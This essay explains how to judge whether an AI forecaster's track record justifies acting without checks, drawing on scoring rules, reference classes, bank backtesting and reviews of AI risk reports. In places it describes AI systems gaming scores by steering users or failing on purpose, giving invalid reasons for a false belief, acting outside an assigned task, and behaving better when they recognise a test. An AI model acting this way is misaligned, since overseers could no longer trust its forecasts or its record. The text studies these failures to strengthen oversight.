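A forecast can change an outcome even if the forecaster does nothing else. Suppose a project has a 70% chance of success if the published forecast is 70%, and each four-point increase in the forecast attracts enough helpers to raise that chance by one point.

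| Forecast | Actual chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.0% | 0.210 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.205 |
| 90% | 75.0% | 0.210 |

The only honest forecast is 70%, because no other forecast matches the chance it produces. But 80% gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score. That score is *f*(1 − *f*) + (*q* − *f*)², where *q* is the forecast and *f* is the chance that results from it. The first term is fixed for events the forecast doesn't affect, but here the forecaster can reduce it by making the outcome more certain. At 80%, that reduction is larger than the penalty the second term adds for the small exaggeration.

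In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that when a forecast can affect its outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score to a dishonest forecast in some cases. They also show that if the outcome's probability depends on the forecast in a smooth but otherwise random way, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at the edge of the range, such as 0% or 100%.

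They also limit how far the forecast can be from the truth. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, the gap is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the example, the influence is 0.25 and the best-scoring forecast is 30 points from 50%, so the limit is 7.5 points, which equals the gap in the table. If the influence were twice as strong, a forecast of 100% would score best, although the actual chance would then be 85%.

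For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that makes the gap as small as they like if they know a limit on the influence. The drawback is that such a rule penalizes errors very unevenly. If the chance can move as much as the forecast does, keeping the gap below one percentage point with their rule means penalizing a small error near 67% more than 100,000 times as heavily as the same error near 50%. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar drawback. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap as small as they like.

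Even an honest forecaster may prefer some outcomes to others. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. If it forecast a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, readers' reactions would make that the actual chance. The expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so on score alone the AI has no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

These results assume that the forecaster knows how its forecasts affect events and seeks the best expected score. The limits on dishonesty also hold only if small changes in the forecast have small effects. An agent that can decide to fail doesn't meet that condition.

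Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training the forecaster as if its forecasts did not affect the outcomes. In the project example, a first forecast of 50% gives a 65% chance of success. The forecaster then learns to say 65%, which raises the chance to 68.75%. Repeating this raises it to 69.7% and then closer to 70%. This training doesn't reward the forecaster for making the outcome more predictable, and under suitable conditions it leads to an honest forecast. If there are several honest forecasts, which one it reaches depends partly on its first forecast.

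### When forecasts guide a choice

A forecaster can also improve its score by steering someone towards a more predictable action. In an example adapted from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, one repair method works 50% of the time and another works 25% of the time. The user picks the method with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead the user to the better method and give an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster says 20% for the better method and 25% for the other, the user picks the worse one, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The log contains no outcome to check the false forecast against, because the user never tries the better method.

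The paper proves that, in general, no ordinary scoring rule solves this problem, even if each method's chance of success stays the same whatever the forecast. One remedy is to run the task several times and score only the gap between the forecast and the actual chance. If a share *s* of *n* attempts succeed, the estimated squared gap is

(*s* − *q*)² − *s*(1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)

The second term removes the expected effect of luck, so an honest forecast scores 0 on average, whether or not the task is predictable. Saying 90% when the true chance is 70% scores 0.04 on average. An agent that predicts failure and fails on purpose also scores 0, so the operator still needs to reward success. An election cannot be repeated, but an agent can often easily retry a software task in a fresh copy of the system.

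*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes scoring several forecasters against each other, so that one's gain is another's loss. This removes the incentive to steer the user's choice, and in a toy experiment it could also eliminate manipulation the forecasters had already learned. But it doesn't protect against a forecaster that controls the outcome after the forecasts are in. If a rival gives an agent a 70% chance of success, the agent can forecast 0%, fail on purpose and win easily. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model where the user can carry out audits.

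### What logical inductors know about themselves

Logical inductors are idealised forecasters that no efficient trader can exploit. They can give probabilities to statements about their own probabilities, and they provably learn to get these right.

Let *p*ₙ be the probability the inductor gives on day *n* to the *n*th statement in an easily generated list, and take a range such as 75% to 85%. By the introspection theorem (4.11.1), the inductor gives a probability near 1 to the claim that *p*ₙ is in the range if *p*ₙ is inside it by more than a small margin, and a probability near 0 if *p*ₙ is outside it by more than that margin. As *n* grows, the margin shrinks to zero and these probabilities approach 1 and 0.

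This holds even for statements that seem designed to defeat the inductor, such as one that is true exactly when the inductor gives it less than an 80% chance on day *n*. If the inductor were confident either way, it would be wrong. Its probabilities for such statements approach 80% so closely that no efficient trader can predict which side of 80% they will fall on.

A logical inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs. Its current probability for a statement approaches the average of the probabilities it expects to give on a chosen later day. If it gives equal chances to a later probability of 90% and one of 30%, its current probability should be about 60%. If it assumes its later probability will be above 80%, it now gives the statement at least about an 80% chance.

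These results don't carry over to trained language models. If an inductor kept misjudging its own probabilities, a trader could profit from the pattern, which the inductor's construction prevents. Training a language model to predict text or complete tasks doesn't rule out such persistent errors. An inductor's probabilities are also definite mathematical facts that it eventually receives proofs of. A language model may give different probabilities when a question is reworded, and it may never learn how its past forecasts turned out.

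Like the calibration theorems, these results hold only in the long run, and they do not guarantee that an inductor will always forecast its own actions well. An inductor can keep a mistaken belief about the results of an action it never takes, because it never observes the outcome.

An evaluator can still test whether a language model's early forecasts anticipate its later ones. If they do, revisions should average about zero over many tasks. In the test by Kaddour and colleagues, average forecasts fell between the first and third quarters of the work, from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. A forecaster that had learned this pattern and trusted its later forecasts would have made lower ones at the start.

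## Deciding whether a record justifies reliance or oversight

Suppose the system in the invented log makes forecast 401, and an operator has to decide whether to act on it without checking. The evaluator has to decide which of the 400 cases with recorded outcomes resemble the new one closely enough to count.

### From past forecasts to the next one

Suppose the new question is about an election six months away. The system's hit rate was 77% over the whole log, 66% in the latest batch, and 70% since the developer replaced the model after the 200th forecast. The current version has answered only 12 election questions with deadlines that far away, and it got nine (75%) right. All four figures are correct, but each describes a different group of past cases, which statisticians call a reference class, and the new forecast belongs to all four.

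The narrowest group looks the most relevant, but nine hits in 12 are compatible with any true rate from about 43% to 95%. A wider group gives a steadier figure but includes questions that have less in common with the new one. A common compromise is to pull the narrow group's rate towards the wide group's. For example, the evaluator can add 20 imaginary forecasts with the current version's 70% hit rate to the 12 real ones, which gives (9 + 14)/(12 + 20) = 72%. The less hit rates have differed between topics in the past, the more imaginary forecasts the evaluator should add.

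Courts and clinics face the same problem when they estimate one person's risk from group frequencies. Dawid describes a study of released offenders in which those with low activity in one brain region during a test had a 52% chance of rearrest within four years, compared with 31% for those with high activity. A newly released man with low activity also belongs to groups defined by his age, criminal record and home town, each with a different rearrest rate. Dawid concludes that there is no entirely satisfactory way to get from group frequencies to one person's risk. He also starts with probabilities for individuals and asks what they imply about groups. This approach gives essentially one value for each person, but only relative to a stated body of information, and the value usually can't be calculated. Two evaluators who know different things about forecast 401 can therefore give it different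 probabilities without either being wrong.

Even a well-chosen group is useful only if the next case behaves like the past ones. Perdomo and Recht illustrate this with a basketball player's free throws. The share of past throws that went in predicts the next throw only if the process behind the throws stays stable, and no statistic of the past throws can establish that. Tests for drift can show that a process changed in the past, but a process that passes them all could still change tomorrow. Evidence for stability has to come from outside the track record, for instance from knowing that the developer has not updated the model and that the questions still come from the same source.

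### What a clean record proves

Some systems have no failures in their logs at all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system has had no failures in n cases, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 300 cases without a failure, the upper limit is about 1%. A system that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without a failure only 4.9% of the time, and a worse system would do so less often.

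The evaluator must fix the 300 cases in advance. If they restart the count after each failure, a system that fails 1% of the time will eventually produce 300 clean cases in a row, on average after about 1,900 cases. Reviewers must also notice the failures. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean cases support an upper bound of 2% on the true failure rate, not 1%.

Correlation weakens the rule. Suppose the 300 cases are 15 groups of 20 related questions, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The effective sample size is about 45, and the limit rises to about 6.5%. If each group always succeeds or fails as a whole, there are effectively only 15 cases, and the limit is 18%.

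A new model version weakens the rule too. If 200 of the 300 cases belong to the old version, the new version's 100 cases set an upper limit of only 3% on its failure rate. On release day it has no cases, so its own record sets no limit. If the developer replaces the model after every 100 cases, no version's own record can set a limit lower than 3%.

The evaluator can also count the old version's cases, but only by assuming that the two versions fail equally often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. One limitation it lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make earlier models a poor guide.

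### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an error costs $100 and a check costs $4. If the hit rate is *h*, acting without a check loses an average of $100(1 − *h*) per forecast. This is more than $4 whenever *h* is below 96%, so the operator should check every forecast if the hit rate is below that threshold. Acting without checks loses an average of $23 per forecast at a hit rate of 77%, but only $1 at 99%.

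This assumes that a check catches every error before it does any damage. If it catches only half, it saves 50(1 − *h*), which exceeds 4 only when the hit rate is below 92%. Following the rule then means checking less because the checks are poor, when it may be better to improve them.

The table shows how the threshold rises with the cost of an error when a check costs 4 and catches every error. The last column gives the number of independent, failure-free cases needed to show with 95% confidence that the system is above the threshold.

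| Cost of an error | Check if the hit rate is below | Clean cases needed to stop checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 6 |
| 100 | 96% | 74 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 748 |
| 10,000 | 99.96% | 7,488 |

A single failure raises the requirement in the second row from 74 cases to 117. For the most damaging errors, few systems will have a long enough record, so the operator will have to keep the check or limit the damage, for example by delaying payments so someone can cancel them.

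Good discrimination can save much of the cost of checking. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time overall, but can sort its forecasts into two halves that are right 99% and 81% of the time. Without the sorting, the operator should check everything, at a cost of 4 per forecast. With it, they can check only the weaker half and accept an expected cost of 1 per forecast from errors in the other, so the average cost falls to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5. The operator should sort forecasts by the logged hit rate for each kind rather than by the system's stated confidence, since systems tend to be overconfident about their own work.

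### Deciding with a range of hit rates

The cost rule gives no single answer if the plausible hit rates lie on both sides of the threshold. If they range from 85% to 97%, for example, acting without checks loses an average of between 3 and 15 per forecast, while checking always costs 4.

A cautious operator can decide by the worst case. The largest possible loss is 4 with checking and 15 without it, so this operator checks. Another operator might average over the possible hit rates, which requires judging how likely each one is. If all rates in the range are equally likely, the average is 91% and the expected loss without checking is 9, so this operator also checks. The two disagree only when the second is fairly optimistic. If the rate must be either 85% or 97%, the second operator stops checking once they are more than 11/12 sure that it is 97%.

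The worst-case rule can waste money when the range barely crosses the threshold. If the hit rate could be anywhere from 95.5% to 99.9%, the rule requires a check, even though checking saves at most 0.5 per forecast and may waste 3.9. Averaging has a different weakness, because the answer depends on weights that the evaluator may have little basis for choosing.

The better method depends on whether more data would narrow the range of hit rates. If it would, checks may be more useful than the rule implies, because they reveal outcomes that would otherwise stay unknown. If the hit rate would instead keep moving between an upper and a lower frequency, a long-run average would hide the bad spells. It is then safer to judge by the worst case, at least when one bad spell could ruin the operator.

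### How bank supervisors grade risk forecasts

Bank supervisors have used a rule of this kind since the 1990s. Banks forecast their trading risk with a figure called value-at-risk, a daily loss that they expect to exceed on only 1% of days. The higher the figure, the more capital a bank has to hold against losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published its test of these forecasts in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions, the days in the past year on which its loss exceeded the forecast. An accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days.

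| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Added to the capital multiplier of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 0 |
| Yellow | 5 | 0.40 |
| | 6 | 0.50 |
| | 7 | 0.65 |
| | 8 | 0.75 |
| | 9 | 0.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 1.00 |

The committee chose three zones because no single cut-off would reliably pass accurate models and catch inaccurate ones. Its probabilities, which assume that the days are independent, imply these results:

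| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it falls in the green zone 44% of the time. An accurate model leaves the green zone in about 11% of years, more often than the committee's 95% cut-off might suggest. The yellow zone starts at five exceptions, the smallest number for which an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of having that many or fewer. That 95% therefore includes years with exactly five exceptions, which count as yellow.

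The penalties roughly offset the forecasts' errors. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers 98% of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the loss at the 99% level is about 1.14 times the loss at the 98% level, so correcting the forecast means raising a multiplier of 3 by 14%, or about 0.4. Banks also have little reason to pass the test by forecasting uselessly wide ranges, because a higher value-at-risk means holding more capital.

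In the yellow zone, the bank has to prove that its model is sound. It must document and explain every exception, and the response depends partly on the explanation. The most serious explanation is an error in the bank's own systems, while a sudden bout of market volatility might cause exceptions in almost any model. In the red zone, the penalty is normally automatic. The committee accepts that ten exceptions caused by one major market shift may not deserve the same response as ten separate incidents. But it allows this excuse only in extraordinary circumstances, since otherwise banks could offer it after every bad year.

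The current version, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, took effect in January 2023. It keeps the same cut-offs, renames the yellow zone amber, and uses multipliers from 1.50 to 2.00. A day with a missing forecast or result counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by losing data. Each trading desk is also tested separately, and loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, in 12 months. The desk test is lenient, since by the 1996 probabilities a desk whose 99% forecasts cover only 95% of days would stay within the limit of 12 about half the time.

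An evaluator can calculate similar zones for an AI forecaster. Under the committee's definitions, the yellow zone for 100 independent forecasts at 80% would start at 27 failures and the red zone at 36. The four batches of the invented log had 14, 18, 26 and 34 failures, so the first three would be green and the last yellow. The operator would then have to show that the forecasts were still sound, perhaps by tracing most of the 34 failures to one unexpected event.

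A one-year count of exceptions reacts slowly to a sudden failure. A bank with no exceptions for 240 days and four in the next ten would still be in the green zone, although an accurate model has about a two-in-a-million chance of four or more exceptions in a given ten days. Continuous alarms would catch such a failure sooner.

### Permission by domain and stakes

The cost rule and the zones support granting permission in steps. An operator might start by using a system's forecasts only as advice, then let it act with a person approving each action, and then let it act alone with random checks. Each step should apply to one domain and one level of stakes. A record of 748 clean cases in scheduling repairs does not justify relying on a system's election forecasts, and 748 clean payments of $50 do not show that it can safely make payments of $50,000.

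The operator also needs a limit on the total amount at risk, because a limit on each action does not prevent large losses when many actions fail together. Suppose a system has taken 100 actions whose outcomes are still unknown, each with a 4% chance of an error that would lose 100. The expected loss is 400 whether or not the errors are related. If they are independent, a loss above 1,000 is very unlikely. But if all 100 actions rely on the same assumption and fail together when it is wrong, there is a 4% chance of losing 10,000.

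Random checks keep the log growing after the operator stops checking everything, but they delay alarms. If the operator checks one forecast in ten, an alarm that needs 29 outcomes will take about 290 forecasts, and every undetected error in the meantime does its full harm. The system must not be able to predict which cases the operator will check.

When an alarm goes off, the operator should immediately lower the system's permission to the level where a person checks every case, without waiting to find the cause. If the alarm is false and the hit rate is still 98%, checking costs on average 2 more per forecast than the errors it prevents. But if the rate has fallen to 66%, each unchecked forecast costs on average 30 more than a checked one. The operator can therefore accept many false alarms to catch one real decline early.

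Permission should be restored more slowly than it is withdrawn, on terms written down in advance. The Basel rules set such terms for trading desks that fail a related test of how well the risk model explains daily profits and losses. These desks must use a standard formula until they reach the test's green zone and have met the limit on exceptions over the past 12 months. A new version of an AI system should return to full checks even if no alarm has gone off. The old version can keep its permission while the new one forecasts the same cases without acting on them.

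### Whether reliability is enough for trust

Philosophers disagree about whether a good record can justify trust in a system whose workings nobody can follow. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that reliability is enough. They hold that scientists can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation with far too many steps for a person to check, if the process usually gives trustworthy results. But a record of past success, such as a log of 400 forecasts, would be only part of the evidence they want for reliability. They also want tests of the program against its design and against measurements, checks that the results survive changes in the assumptions, and the judgement of experts.

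Others think that trust requires reasons, or an understanding of the mechanism, because you can't tell from a record alone whether a system forecasts well or benefits from a coincidence. For example, a system that copies market prices will have an excellent record on questions with a market. Predicting that it will fail on questions without a market requires knowing how it works, not just its hit rate.

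Defenders of reliability can reply that people often trust things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. But every aspirin tablet contains the same drug, whereas the next version of an AI model may work differently from the last. Understanding how a model works is most useful for judging whether a change matters, which its past record can't show.

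Asking the system for its reasons is a poor substitute for understanding it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that an AI model often gave invalid reasons for a false belief that allowed it to continue with its task. All the invalid reasons they identified supported that belief. The Basel rules for trading desks instead test part of the mechanism against data. A desk's forecasts must pass the count of exceptions, and the daily profits and losses calculated by its risk model must also closely match those from the bank's pricing system.

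A different proposal is that our confidence in a conclusion should equal the expected reliability of whoever reached it. Roger White's *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) examines this rule and its difficulties. The rule is attractive for AI forecasts. If a system's 80% forecasts have recently come true 66% of the time, we should be 66% confident in its next 80% forecast, however persuasive its argument.

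One problem is that a system's overall reliability can be very different from the reliability of a particular answer. Suppose a system predicts whether factories will have a serious accident this year, and correctly classifies 90% of those that will and 90% of those that won't. If 1% of factories have an accident, then out of 1,000 factories it correctly warns 9 and wrongly warns 99. A warning is therefore right only about 8% of the time, although the system is right 90% of the time overall. A defender of the rule can answer that we should judge a warning by the reliability of warnings, not of all answers.

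The rule also seems to ignore evidence about the case itself. If an operator sees that the system has misread the date in a question, they shouldn't stay 66% confident in the answer. The defender can again narrow the group, this time to forecasts with misread dates, but the log may contain no others. Each narrowing makes the rule more plausible but leaves fewer past cases to apply it to, which is the reference class problem again. The record is a sensible starting point, and the operator should move away from it when they have specific evidence about the case.

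### Records that carry over badly

Conditional questions ask what will happen if something else does, such as whether the stock market will crash if the opposition wins an election. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions around November 2025, and that the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions. A track record on these questions also grows slowly, because a forecast can be scored only if the condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance, 400 questions will give only about 40 scorable forecasts.

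Even perfect conditional forecasts can mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a decision. Suppose the economy is already weak in half of all election years. In those years, the opposition wins 80% of the time and a recession follows 60% of the time, whoever wins. In the other years, the figures are 20% and 10%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will give a 50% chance of recession if the opposition wins and 20% if it loses, even though the election result doesn't affect the economy.

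Alexander describes two ways to deal with this. An AI system can make separate forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, such as a weak economy or a war, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. At least one company tries something similar, but no studies show how well it works. To test causal forecasts, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and observe the effect. The results may not carry over to real politics, but researchers can't run such a test on a real election.

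The risk of a rare disaster is also hard to judge from a track record. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10,000 per case, an evaluator would need about 30,000 independent cases without one. A good score on ordinary questions is little help, because a system can be well calibrated between 20% and 80% and still assign a 1% probability to events that happen 5% of the time. The size of a failure matters as well as its frequency. The Basle Committee considered losses far above the forecast more worrying than losses just above it, but it graded banks' models by the number of such losses, so both kinds counted equally.

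Higher stakes can change the conditions that produced a record. Nobody gains much by misleading a system that forecasts football scores for a research project. But if a fund starts trading millions of dollars on the system's forecasts, other traders have a reason to plant false stories where its search tool will find them. The hit rate from the research project doesn't reflect such attacks, so the first use at higher stakes should have full checks, even after a long, good record.

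### Systems that recognise a test

A record from tests may not apply to real use if the system can tell the two apart. Suppose a system behaves acceptably 99.9% of the time when it recognises a test and 95% of the time when it doesn't, and it recognises 90% of tests. It will behave acceptably in about 99.4% of tests, but in only 95% of real uses if it never suspects a test there. With the earlier costs, someone relying on the test record would stop checking, even though the 95% rate justifies continuing. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 99.4% more precisely.

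In the UK institute's report, Järviniemi and colleagues tested several models in simulations after an AI model took harmful actions outside its assigned task. Newer models from the same developer misbehaved less often, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. The models also often took actions that they said, when asked separately, would harm real people. A good record of answers about right and wrong is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act during a long task.

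The simulations can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that believes nothing is real may do things it otherwise would not. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some models express the same belief in real use. Good behaviour in a recognised test deserves less weight. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the companies' alignment benchmarks. Random checks of real work, which the system cannot distinguish from unchecked work, are better evidence than either.

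A system may also have a clean record because it is not capable of causing serious harm. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's assessment of the risk that misaligned models could cause a catastrophe. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But their main reason was the models' limited capability, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and they did not think the evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

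Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If a system has caused no disasters because it was not capable enough, its record contains no cases where it could have caused one but didn't. An operator who relies on limited capability therefore has to retest every new version's capability and keep the checks in place until the results are in.
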